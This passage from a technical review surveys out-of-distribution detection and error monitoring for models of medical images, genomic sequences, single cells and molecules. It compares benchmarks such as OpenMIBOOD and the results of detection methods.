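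Training on outliers replaces the formula for p(x | OOD) with examples. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a classifier trained to separate ordinary cases from outliers learns the best possible ranking, given unlimited data, if the outliers in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. They also derive what outlier exposure computes in that ideal case. With K classes, its score, which is higher for more familiar images, is

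P(ordinary | x) × (c − 1/K) + 1/K

where c is the probability of the most likely class if the image is ordinary. With two labels, an image that is certainly OOD scores 0.5. A perfectly ordinary mole that is equally likely to be benign or malignant also scores 0.5. A separate detector that estimates only P(ordinary | x) would tell them apart, so in this respect an external detector has an advantage. In experiments on small photographs, however, several such methods performed about equally well when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in the same way.

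The outliers used in training must resemble those the detector will meet in use, which is a demanding condition. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else that they illustrated with cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Training on example outliers is therefore better suited to failures that staff can predict, as with the lung-tumour detector of Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan. That detector is not guaranteed to catch a disease that nobody expected.

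### From unfamiliar to wrong

Even a perfect OOD detector would not show whether the primary model is wrong about the cases the detector flags. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a related limit for dynamic systems that may become unstable under new conditions. If enough deployment conditions lie outside the range of the baseline data, two systems can behave identically throughout the baseline even though only one warrants an alarm in deployment. The available data are the same for both, so a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on one system has at most a 5% chance of a correct alarm on the other.

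A model trained on patients up to age 80 may start to receive patients over 90. A given blood value might indicate the same risk at 90 as at 80, or twice the risk, and an input detector would give the same alarm either way. To find out which is true, the hospital needs outcomes from some of the older patients, or medical evidence about whether the blood value relates to risk in the same way at that age.

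## Benchmarks on medical images

Patients' outcomes are slow to collect, so most tests of detectors don't use them. Researchers pick one dataset as the ordinary data, train a primary model on part of it and hold out some of the rest. They then pick other datasets and label them OOD. Each detector scores the held-out ordinary images and the OOD images, and its AUROC measures how well it separates the two. Researchers then rank the detectors by AUROC.

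The ranking of detectors depends heavily on which datasets the researchers pick. Chest X-rays are easy to separate from photographs of cats, but few hospitals need a detector that does this. X-rays from two hospitals are much harder to tell apart, and it is debatable whether a detector should separate them at all.

### OpenMIBOOD

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 datasets into three benchmarks and tests 24 detection methods on each. It labels the shifted images as covariate-shifted, near-OOD or far-OOD.

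| Benchmark | Task of the primary model | Covariate-shifted | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Recognize dividing cells in stained tissue | Other scanners | Other cancers, in people and dogs | Cervical cells and breast needle samples, with other stains |
| Endoscopy | Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Smoke in the picture | Other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney surgery | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
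| Brain MRI | Tell Alzheimer's patients from people with normal cognition | Another scanner, another MRI setting (T2) | Strokes, large tumours, CT scans of the same people | Heart and abdomen |

Gutbrod and colleagues also report FPR95, but their version seems to reverse the definition given earlier. The published values are all multiples of 1/251, 1/427 or 1/181, and the three benchmarks have 251, 427 and 181 ordinary test images. So the figure must be the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. The table below calls it the false-alarm rate and gives the worst and best results among the 24 methods.

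| Benchmark | AUROC, covariate-shifted | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | False-alarm rate, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 0.48 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.92 | 0.56 to 1.00 | 96% to 25% |
| Endoscopy | 0.29 to 0.72 | 0.38 to 0.97 | 0.23 to 0.99 | 100% to 11% |
| Brain MRI | 0.34 to 1.00 | 0.26 to 0.99 | 0.24 to 1.00 | 96% to 0% |

MDSEns ranked first or tied for first everywhere except on surgical smoke. It measures Mahalanobis distances at several layers of the primary model and takes their weighted sum. Its near-OOD AUROC averaged 0.96 over the three benchmarks. The runner-up, ViM, which combines features with logits, averaged 0.81, and DICE, last of the 24 methods, averaged 0.45.

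Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the results of the winner, MDSEns, may mislead. In the pathology benchmark, the method mostly detected differences in equipment. Five sets of slides showed other cancers and also came from other scanners or laboratories, and MDSEns separated each from the ordinary slides with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more. Two further sets showed other cancers but came from the same laboratory, scanner and staining protocol as the training slides. For these, the AUROC was 0.72 and 0.74, and catching 95% of the slides showing other cancers would have meant flagging 84% and 87% of the ordinary ones.

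It also benefited from OOD examples, because its weights come from a regression on both ordinary and OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the settings of other methods on near-OOD examples too. A hospital facing an unexpected shift would have no such examples.

Many detection scores did worse than chance in endoscopy. On the pig surgery pictures, methods based only on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34. When the classifier labelled an ordinary picture "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79%, compared with 94% when it gave the label to a robotic instrument in pig surgery.

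On frames with a medium amount of smoke, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.24 and even MDSEns had only 0.46, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke often drifts well away from the instrument, which the classifier's features mostly describe. That could explain an AUROC near 0.5 but not one of 0.24. The way the videos were divided may explain the lower figure. The ordinary test frames all came from one operation that was absent from the training data, while the smoky frames came from five operations, four of which had also supplied the training frames. The detectors may therefore have scored smoky frames from familiar operations as more normal than clear frames from a new one.

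The ranking also differed from the one on ImageNet's everyday photographs, where methods that use only probabilities or logits did better than methods that use only features. In the medical near-OOD tests, the feature methods averaged 0.66 in pathology, 0.71 in endoscopy and 0.92 in brain MRI, while the probability and logit methods averaged 0.56, 0.49 and 0.52. ViM came closest to doing well on both, with 0.81 on medical images and 0.72 on ImageNet. A developer who chose a detector from the ImageNet results would probably get a poor one for medical use. The reasons are unclear, but Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the lower variety of medical images plays a part.

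All 24 methods are internal scores, so a hospital could not run them on a closed product. OpenMIBOOD does not test autoencoders, density models of the images themselves, or distances computed with a separate encoder. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest also comparing input data directly with the training data. They cite Vasiliuk and colleagues (2023), who found that simple comparisons of image brightness did about as well on 3D scans as methods that use a network's deeper layers.

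### Separately trained detectors

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD) has no primary model, so entrants work from the scans alone. They train their detectors on MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of people over 50 referred for colonoscopy. The test scans contain artificial corruptions and alterations, as well as medical conditions absent from the training scans. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, performance varied substantially between types of anomaly, and no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

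Lotfi and colleagues trained their normalizing flow separately from the primary model, but it takes that model's features as input. They compared it with ten internal scores in two tests. The first used MedMNIST, a public collection of medical images 28 pixels wide, with cross-sections of the abdomen from CT scans as the ordinary data. The flow had an AUROC of 0.938, and the best internal score, ViM, had 0.881. The flow separated skin, retina, blood and tissue images from the ordinary data perfectly, and chest X-rays almost perfectly. For abdominal CT images sliced in two other directions, its AUROC was 0.78 and 0.86.

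The second test used full 3D brain scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The flow's AUROC fell to 0.846, against 0.809 for the Mahalanobis distance. To catch 95% of the OOD scans, it would have had to flag 68% of the ordinary ones. The results differed greatly by type of shift:

| Type of shift | Average AUROC | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Different organ | 1.00 | None |
| Different type of brain scan | 0.94 | FLAIR, another MRI setting (0.88) |
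| Artificial faults | 0.91 | Lower resolution (0.62) |
| Different patients | 0.70 | Patients from sub-Saharan Africa (0.60) |
| Different diagnosis | 0.68 | Stroke (0.59) |

The methods ranked differently even on these two medical tests. The Mahalanobis distance came last on MedMNIST, with 0.65, but was the best internal score on the brain scans. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.86 on MedMNIST and 0.47 on the brain scans.

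The stroke result is also far below the AUROC of 0.95 that a plain Mahalanobis distance reached in OpenMIBOOD, although both benchmarks took their stroke scans from the same public collection, ATLAS. A likely reason is that OpenMIBOOD's ordinary brain scans come from a single research project, so the stroke scans differ from them in hospital and equipment as well as in disease. Lotfi and colleagues drew their training scans from many centres, and about half of their ordinary test scans came from a hospital in Bern that had supplied no training scans. A detector that only recognized where a scan came from would have done badly in their test.

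Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan evaluated their random forest, which learns from labelled outliers, on 2,232 CT scans. Of these, 140 were ordinary lung-cancer scans. The forest separated scans of kidney cancer and of healthy abdomens perfectly. Their near-OOD sets were chest scans showing other conditions, and their FPR95 has the usual meaning, the share of OOD scans let through:

| Near-OOD scans | AUROC, random forest | FPR95, random forest | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance on the same features |
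|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lung | 0.958 | 15% | 0.873 |
| Patients without COVID-19 | 0.933 | 26% | 0.845 |

Labelled outliers and a more flexible classifier together raised AUROC by about nine points over the Mahalanobis distance, which was fitted to ordinary scans only. The choice of features mattered less for the second set, where a forest trained with the same outliers but on standard measurements of tumour shape and texture reached 0.913.

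Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also tested two kinds of scan that no forest had trained on. Averaging several forests gave an AUROC of 0.947 for active COVID-19 and 0.973 for breast cancer. The COVID-19 scans came from the same archive as one of the training sets, so they were not entirely new. When the primary model had outlined 4.3 cubic centimetres or less of supposed tumour, the averaged forests missed 54% to 69% of near-OOD scans, depending on the set.

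The easiest of these tests is in *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from the company VUNO. The study uses 61,143 images, and the detectors only have to decide whether an image is a standard colour photograph of the retina. One detector is a set of decision trees using 39 hand-made features, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and the other is a neural network. Both were trained on labelled examples of each kind of image, and both had an AUROC of 1.000.

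On images from outside the main dataset, the trees were right 98.5% to 99.9% of the time, depending on resolution, and the network 99.5% to 100%. But a detector that rejected every image would have been right 96% of the time, because 96% of the outside images were not standard colour photographs of the retina. Two of the four outside sources also appear in the list of training sources.

The study recommends the trees because they took 31 milliseconds per image at the lowest resolution, while the network took 183 on the same kind of processor. But loading the model and the image took 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds, and a hospital server would keep the model in memory. Without loading, the trees took 16 milliseconds and the network 10. The trees still have the advantage that staff can see which features led to a rejection.

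Kahya and colleagues tested their training-free detector on more than 14,700 pathology slides from five sources. The ordinary slides showed the two commonest types of lung cancer. With TITAN, the encoder that summarizes a whole slide, the results were:

| OOD slides | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A different staining method | 0.9996 |
| Far-OOD: brain, skin and womb cancers | 0.937 to 0.991 |
| Near-OOD: breast, colon and pancreatic cancers | 0.951 to 0.988 |
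| Lung tissue without cancer | 0.973 and 0.976 |
| Rare lung cancers | 0.870 |

All eight near-OOD sets had a higher AUROC than the womb and skin cancers in the far-OOD group, although the near-OOD cancers were expected to be harder to detect because they share the glandular structure of one of the lung cancers. Rare lung cancers, which a lung-cancer classifier is especially likely to encounter, were the hardest to detect. The best of the alternatives shown for them, the Mahalanobis distance, reached an AUROC of 0.797.

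On average, the detector beat all 40 methods in the comparison, but the setup may have put them at a disadvantage. Most of the 40 need a classifier, so Kahya and colleagues trained one on the same encoders' features. They chose an image network because most of the methods assume one, so they had to reshape each slide's list of 768 numbers into a tiny image. The new detector's performance also depended heavily on the encoder. With CONCH, which encodes small patches, its AUROC on one set of colon-cancer slides fell from 0.987 to 0.812.

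A single example slide per class can improve detection greatly. Kahya and colleagues reversed the stains, so that slides with the special stain were in-distribution and brain-tumour slides with the standard stain were OOD. Text descriptions alone gave an AUROC of 0.15, far below chance, and adding the example slide raised it to 0.996. But a change of stain is an extreme covariate shift, so this result is only weak evidence that the method would detect images from a slightly different scanner.

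### What counts as out-of-distribution

A brain scan from a new scanner still shows a patient with or without Alzheimer's disease, so the classifier's labels apply to it. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such a scan. OpenOOD, the benchmark of everyday photographs that OpenMIBOOD builds on, includes a test that groups covariate-shifted images with the ordinary ones. A detector loses points for flagging the shifted images, since a good classifier should be able to handle them.

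Gutbrod and colleagues take a different view for medicine, where training data are often too scarce to make a classifier robust. It may therefore be more useful to detect images from a new scanner than to hope that the classifier handles them correctly. They want researchers to measure detection and robustness separately.

Hong and colleagues, in a review that Gutbrod and colleagues discuss, object to using labels to categorize shifts. A classifier trained on X-rays may still read a low-contrast X-ray correctly but will probably do much worse on a CT scan, yet the usual scheme puts both in the same category because the same diagnoses apply. Hong and colleagues therefore divide shifts into covariate, semantic and contextual ones. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that this division leaves out some semantic shifts, such as a change of species. They keep the older categories but also count a dataset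 as near-OOD if its context differs enough to make unreliable answers likely.

Under this rule, CT scans of the brain are near-OOD, even when they show the same people as the MRI scans, because the loss of brain tissue is harder to see on CT. T2 scans are only covariate-shifted. The rule depends on what the benchmark's designers expect the classifier to handle, and other designers have different expectations. Lotfi and colleagues count a change of MRI setting as fully OOD but scans from the new hospital in Bern as ordinary. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained their primary model to outline tumours on scans from Siemens machines, and their ordinary test set includes scans from GE machines. A detector that flagged every new scanner would do well on OpenMIBOOD's scanner test but lose points in the other two studies.

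### Scoring monitors on wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers do not need to settle this dispute. The purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong predictions, so they propose scoring it on how well it does that. If f(x) is the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the model's scope is

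D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and flags all others. This definition doesn't require a boundary between familiar and foreign data, and researchers can apply it to any labelled test set by checking the model's answers against the labels.

The boundary between in-distribution and OOD images is hard to draw even in simple cases. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. They see no principled way to decide at which step the photographs become OOD.

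Even a perfect OOD detector would reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Given 1,000 of the original photographs and 1,000 from the first brightening step, it would flag exactly the brightened ones, for an AUROC of 1. But the classifier was right about 804 of those, so about 80% of the flags would be unnecessary. The detector would also accept the classifier's 63 wrong answers on the original photographs, missing 24% of the 259 errors. The unnecessary flags disappear only when the OOD images belong to classes the model does not know.

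Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors, all internal scores, with two networks and 27 OOD datasets containing new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks on the classifier. The researchers found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD data does not show which one catches errors best. Monitors also improved when they were trained without the images that the classifier got wrong. All the images showed everyday subjects, such as animals, vehicles and house numbers, so the sizes of these effects may differ in medicine.

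Later papers on monitoring have taken up the proposal. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to camera-based aircraft landing, widens the scope to include inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. This suits tasks such as outlining a tumour, where an answer is rarely exactly right.

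The medical benchmarks contain both kinds of mismatch. OpenMIBOOD's Alzheimer's classifier had an F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false positives, of only 0.74 on ordinary scans, and even a perfect OOD detector would flag none of its errors there. In the lung-tumour study, the primary model outlined no tumour in about a third of the kidney-cancer and healthy abdominal scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan call this the favourable outcome, yet their rule gives such scans the highest possible anomaly score. That score is a success on an OOD benchmark, but on a benchmark of errors it would be a false alarm wherever the scan contained no lung tumour.

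Measuring how well a monitor detects foreign data is still useful. A classifier with two possible answers is right about half the time even if it guesses. If it guesses on foreign data such as CT scans, a score based on the classifier's errors penalizes the monitor for flagging the correct guesses, although no doctor should rely on those either.

An overall error score can also hide a complete failure on rare foreign data. For example, suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary scans wrong, and 40 of 50 scans from a faulty machine. A monitor that catches 900 of the ordinary errors and none from the faulty machine still catches 87% of all errors, but it would not alert the hospital to the faulty machine.

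Error scores are also specific to one version of the primary model, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge. When a vendor updates its product, the set of wrong answers changes and researchers must score every monitor again. The update does not affect how well an external detector separates images from two scanners.

Researchers can report both measures from the same experiment if the test images have labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel did so in 2017 when they tested the maximum softmax probability, though they treated detecting out-of-distribution inputs and detecting wrong answers as separate problems. For medical images, a useful report would list the detector's AUROC for each shifted dataset, the primary model's accuracy on that dataset, and the share of the model's errors that the detector caught. A reader could then see whether a shift the detector missed had reduced the model's accuracy.

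Guérin and colleagues also mention a definition that combines the two ideas, under which a set of images counts as OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user sets. This is close to the definition of a harmful shift, and it would suit a hospital that checks a batch of scans every month. But the definition applies to sets of images, so a radiologist could not use it to decide whether to rely on the model's answer for a single scan.

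## Benchmarks on genomes, cells and molecules

An OOD scan in a hospital is usually a nuisance, often caused by a new scanner or a mistake, but an OOD case in a biology laboratory may be a discovery. Biologists sequence soil and sort cells partly to find undescribed species and cell types, and chemists look for compounds unlike existing drugs. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a bacterial classifier may receive more unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones.

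Missing a new species can also harm a patient. Some laboratories look for an infection by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample and comparing it with a database of known genomes. Voigt, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *NGS read classification using AI*, point out that when this search finds no pathogen, the patient may have none, or the pathogen's genome may be missing from the database.

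It is also easy to test models badly on biological data, because many of the items are related. Bacteria share genes through common descent, all of one person's cells share a genome, and chemists make families of compounds by varying one molecule. If a dataset has 50 families of 20 compounds each, and a developer picks 10% of the compounds at random for testing, each test compound will have about 17 relatives in the training set. A model can do well by remembering those relatives, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new family. Holding out five whole families for testing would be fairer.

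Hospitals face a milder version of this problem when one patient has several scans, and they can solve it by keeping each patient's scans together. Species are harder to separate, since a new species may belong to a known genus and a new genus to a known family. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* therefore asks researchers to name what they held out. New donors, new cell types and new laboratories each test a different ability, and a combined score can hide a failure on the hardest one.

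### DNA from unknown bacteria

Ren and colleagues built a benchmark that holds out whole genera, which are groups of related species, by date of discovery. A classifier is trained on ten genera known before 2011, including *Escherichia* and *Salmonella*. The OOD test data come from 60 genera discovered after the start of 2016, and another 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 are available for tuning. The ordinary test data also come from genomes released after the start of 2016, but these belong to the original ten genera. Each input is a DNA fragment 250 bases long, a common length for sequencing machines.

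One external detector in the study is a density model that predicts each base (A, C, G or T) from the bases before it and needs no genus labels. Its likelihood separated new genera from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. This is another case of the density paradox. Ren and colleagues found that the likelihood depended heavily on GC content, the share of bases that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. An unknown genus can therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC content.

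Suppose a model has learned only that G and C each make up 30% of the training DNA, and A and T each 20%. A 250-base fragment with 70% GC has 75 more Gs and Cs than one with 40% GC. Each G or C in place of an A or T adds log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, to the log-likelihood, so the total is higher by about 30, whatever genus the fragment comes from.

To remove this effect, the researchers train a second model, the background model, on the same DNA after replacing some of the bases at random. Replacing 10% to 20% worked well. The mutations destroy the patterns characteristic of each genus but leave the base composition roughly as it was. With p for the main model and p₀ for the background model, the score is

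s(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

In the example, a background model with the same base frequencies would also score the first fragment about 30 higher, so the difference would cancel.

This likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, the best result in the comparison. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.695 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.525. Even with the ratio, a threshold that correctly classifies 80% of one group misclassifies 47% of the other. Detection tended to be better for genera genetically further from the ten known ones (correlation 0.57), so a close relative of a known pathogen is probably among the hardest to recognize as new.

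### What genomic language models have changed

Genomic language models learn from unlabelled DNA by predicting hidden or upcoming bases. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) trained one this way, then trained it further to classify the ten genera. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.775 with this model, compared with 0.648 with a small network. Training an additional classifier with a few example fragments of unknown bacteria raised AUROC from 0.767 to 0.885. However, the examples came from the same 60 genera as the test data, so this result shows how well a detector recognizes genera it was trained on.

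The figure of 0.775 also depended on when training stopped. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, followed the AUROC as training went on:

| Network | Mahalanobis, early in training | Mahalanobis, end of training | Relative Mahalanobis, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.662 | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Language model | 0.775 | 0.559 | 0.720 |

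Over the same period, the small network's accuracy on known genera rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, so the distance became a worse detector as the classifier improved. A developer who wants to stop at the early peak needs OOD examples to find it. The relative distance avoids most of the decline, but its 0.720 is below the 0.755 that the likelihood ratio reached in 2019 with a much simpler model.

Current models are far larger. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DNA from wastewater to help monitor for pandemics. Flagging fragments with high prediction error under this model separated wastewater DNA from human, mouse and random sequences, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94. But the wastewater fragments came from the model's training data, and these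 are far-OOD comparisons. A new bacterium's DNA would probably resemble that of known microbes much more than mouse DNA does.

Unlike these tests, *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (Jiang, Liu and Wang, 2025) checked whether unfamiliar DNA leads to wrong predictions, using 12 models. The researchers took artificial gene constructs that work in living cells and rearranged their parts on a computer so that they could no longer work, for example by moving the signal that ends transcription in front of the gene. A model detected a type of damage if it gave the broken constructs significantly lower likelihoods than the working ones. Nine of the 12 models detected fewer than half the types of damage on at least one of five datasets.

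Success depended strongly on the log-likelihood the model gave the working construct. On one set of *E. coli* constructs, the model NT-2.5B-MS failed almost completely when this value was below −27, but succeeded well over 80% of the time when it was above −22. A low value was a useful warning of errors, though the cut-off differed between datasets. To succeed 85% of the time, the same model needed a value of about −20 on one yeast dataset and −16 on a human one.

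This warning can fail on repetitive sequences. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) found that protein language models give abnormally high likelihoods to sequences with repeated motifs. A model can predict later copies of a motif from the first, so even an implausible protein can get a high likelihood. GC content has a similar effect in DNA.

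For many new organisms, nobody can check a model's predictions. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained models on human data to predict where proteins bind to RNA, then applied them to eight coronavirus genomes. Three internal scores separated viral from human sequences with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.89. At a threshold that flags 5% of human sequences, they flagged only 26% to 41% of the viral ones. No binding measurements exist for these proteins on the viral genomes, so the error rate among the unflagged predictions is unknown.

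### Answering at a higher rank

A species classifier that cannot identify the species can still name the genus or family, while a tumour classifier usually has no less specific answer to give. *Robust taxonomic classification of uncharted microbial sequences and bins* (von Meijenfeldt, Arkhipova and colleagues, 2019) showed that copying the label of the closest database match often gives too specific an answer, especially for lineages far from any known one. The paper's method names a low rank, such as a species, only when the database contains close relatives.

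Kakabra, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonova*, use a classifier that computes a confidence at every taxonomic rank and stops at the most specific one that meets its threshold. They also separate misclassification (choosing the wrong species when the right one is in the reference database) from over-classification (naming a species when the right one is absent), which a single accuracy figure would combine. A classifier can be good at avoiding one error and poor at avoiding the other. In the tests in *MetageNN*, Kraken2, MetaMaps and MEGAN-LR did best when the species was in the database, but the neural network MetageNN and the program MMseqs2 had the highest sensitivity when it was missing.

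### Cell types missing from the atlas

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of around 15,000 genes in each of thousands of cells. To identify each cell's type, researchers often train a classifier on a reference atlas, a collection of cells that experts have labelled. The classifier assigns every new cell to one of the atlas's types, even if the cell belongs to none of them.

The simplest remedy is a confidence threshold. *SpikGPT* (2025) labels a cell "Unknown" if no type has a probability of at least 0.95. When the developers left alpha cells out of training, this rule caught a large proportion of them in a pancreas dataset. But confidence can also be low for cells between two known types. Saran and colleagues measured uncertainty in bone-marrow cells with three methods. In two of them, the most uncertain cells lay at the border between natural killer cells and activated T cells,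 where the classifier made its mistakes. One of those methods rated every cell as uncertain, although the classifier was 98% to 99% accurate.

A vote among a cell's nearest neighbours has a different weakness, because it can be unanimous even when those neighbours are far away. This may be why a weighted nearest-neighbour method did worse than two models designed to measure uncertainty when *Uncertainty Quantification for Atlas-Level Cell Type Transfer* (2022) left B cells, mast cells and ionocytes out of the atlas one at a time.

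López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*, use an external detector. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the gene activity of the reference cells, and conformal p-values convert its reconstruction errors into flags. Cells that pass go to a classifier, which returns a set of plausible types for each. In ten experiments, the researchers removed one cell type at a time from the reference but kept it in the new data:

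| Tissue | Reference cells | New cells |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | Immune cells from healthy donors | Healthy lungs, or lungs of cancer patients |
| Pancreas | Three people | A fourth person |
| Breast | 12 samples from preventive mastectomies | Four samples from breast reductions |
| Mouse embryo | One sequencing batch | Another batch |

The detector reportedly identified the missing cell types effectively. In one of the mouse experiments, the permitted false-alarm rate was 15%, so up to about one familiar cell in seven could be falsely flagged even under ideal conditions.

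In the cancer data, a cell can also be "new" in more than one sense. An immune cell in a tumour may belong to a familiar type but have very unusual gene activity. Flagging that cell would be a false alarm to a researcher naming cell types, but one studying how tumours change immune cells might want to see it.

### How batch effects imitate novelty

The false-alarm guarantee requires the reference cells and the new cells of familiar types to be exchangeable. Batch effects, which are differences in measured gene activity caused by the laboratory, the machine or the sample preparation rather than by the cells, often violate this requirement. Suppose a new sample has 9,900 familiar cells and 100 of an unknown type. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags about 495 familiar cells. If a batch effect raises the rate to 30%, the detector flags about 2,970 familiar cells, and even if it also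 catches all 100 unknown cells, they make up only about 3% of the flags.

For some of their experiments, López-De-Castro and colleagues reduced batch effects with Harmony, a program that aligns new cells with the reference before analysis. But alignment can also move a new cell type closer to a known one, because Harmony cannot always separate differences caused by the machine from differences between the cells, particularly if the new type appears in only one batch.

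Changing the measuring instrument can shift the data more than a large biological difference does. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* tested models trained on gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells. The strongest shift came from replacing RNA sequencing with microarrays, an older way to measure gene activity. Leukaemia samples taken directly from patients produced a weaker shift when measured with RNA sequencing. Medical images have the same problem, as seen in the pathology slides from other laboratories.

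### The applicability domain

Chemists call the range of inputs on which a model can be trusted its applicability domain. They use the term for quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property such as toxicity from a compound's structure. *ExNCDIA*, which presents a model of a dangerous drug side effect, notes that defining the domain is a core requirement of the OECD's validation principles for QSAR models. However, *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that about 37% of models for predicting thyroid disruption (32 models) had no explicitly defined domain.

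Chemists have no single agreed way to define it either. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library, offers 11 methods, including nearest-neighbour distances, boxes around the training data and Hotelling's T². *Titania*, a tool for predicting molecular properties, uses a distance threshold:

threshold = d + Zσ

To find d and σ, the developers compute the distances between all pairs of training compounds and keep only those below the average. The mean of the remaining distances is d, and their standard deviation is σ. Z is usually 0.5. Suppose four compounds have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 3 and 7. The six distances (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7) average 3.8. The three distances below the average have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 2.5. If the tool compares each new compound with its nearest training compound, a value of 9 lies inside the domain and a value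 of 10 lies outside. The formula doesn't use prediction errors, so developers would have to test separately whether predictions get worse beyond the threshold.

*ToxLens* (2026) tested this for a model that predicts several kinds of toxicity. It divided the test compounds into quarters by their Tanimoto similarity to the nearest training compound, which is the number of structural features the two compounds share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The model's average AUROC rose from 0.77 in the least similar quarter to 0.86 in the most similar, and its probabilities were also better calibrated for similar compounds. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for binding to the oestrogen receptor but changed little for a standard test of DNA damage, so the paper warns against treating similarity as a rule for individual molecules.

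How well distance predicts error also depends on how the software describes a molecule. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) used several kinds of description to rank test molecules by distance to their nearest training molecule, then measured how much the error fell when a model kept only the closest ones. A new description based on molecular geometry gave the largest reduction in five of seven tasks. Two laboratories with the same training compounds but different descriptions could therefore flag different molecules as too unfamiliar, and one might give much better warnings.

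Distance-based detectors fail more fundamentally at activity cliffs, where a small change in structure causes a large change in a property. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models were least accurate there. A compound beside a cliff may be almost identical to a training compound, so distance-based detectors would not flag it. The same can happen in a hospital if two patients have nearly the same recorded data but differ in something nobody measured. At a cliff, however, the difference is visible in the structure, and the model has failed to learn that it matters.

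When a program generates molecules and uses the primary model to choose among them, the model's high confidence can't also serve as an independent check, because the molecules were selected for it. *PROFIS* searches for molecules on which the classifier is highly confident, so it uses distance to the training data as the check instead. In *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), a model gave 18,992 generated molecules a probability above 99% of having a smell. Of these, 93.0% were inside the applicability domain under a similarity threshold derived from the training data, but only 55.7% were under a stricter threshold.

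Discarding every molecule outside the domain would favour the least original ones, since coverage fell steadily as structures became more novel. A molecule can still be both novel and inside the domain, because the domain depends on the model's training data, while novelty depends on which compounds chemists already know. About a quarter of the candidates were inside the domain at an intermediate threshold but unlike the compounds in two other reference collections. For molecules outside the domain, a flag can be a reason to run an experiment. A chemist can choose to make an unfamiliar compound and measure the property, which also provides a new training example, whereas a hospital has much less freedom to choose which outcomes it observes.

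## Controlled experiments that change one feature of the data

Real shifts usually change several things at once. A new hospital has different scanners, patients and staff, so when a detector raises an alarm there, nobody knows which difference caused it. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering only one feature of existing data. If the detector's score changes, the altered feature must be responsible. However, a recoloured photograph or a hand-sorted set of patients may not resemble any data a hospital will receive.

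### Recolouring ink and colour charts

Anthony and colleagues used this approach to study how an artefact's colour affects its detection. They sorted 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact, mostly ink marks or colour charts beside moles, and tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 settings. The lesions in their training photographs were reddish brown on average, and most detectors were better at finding artefacts of a similar colour. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

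Here, OOD images became easier to detect as they became more similar to the training data, the opposite of what researchers usually expect. Anthony and colleagues call this the "invisible gorilla effect", after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

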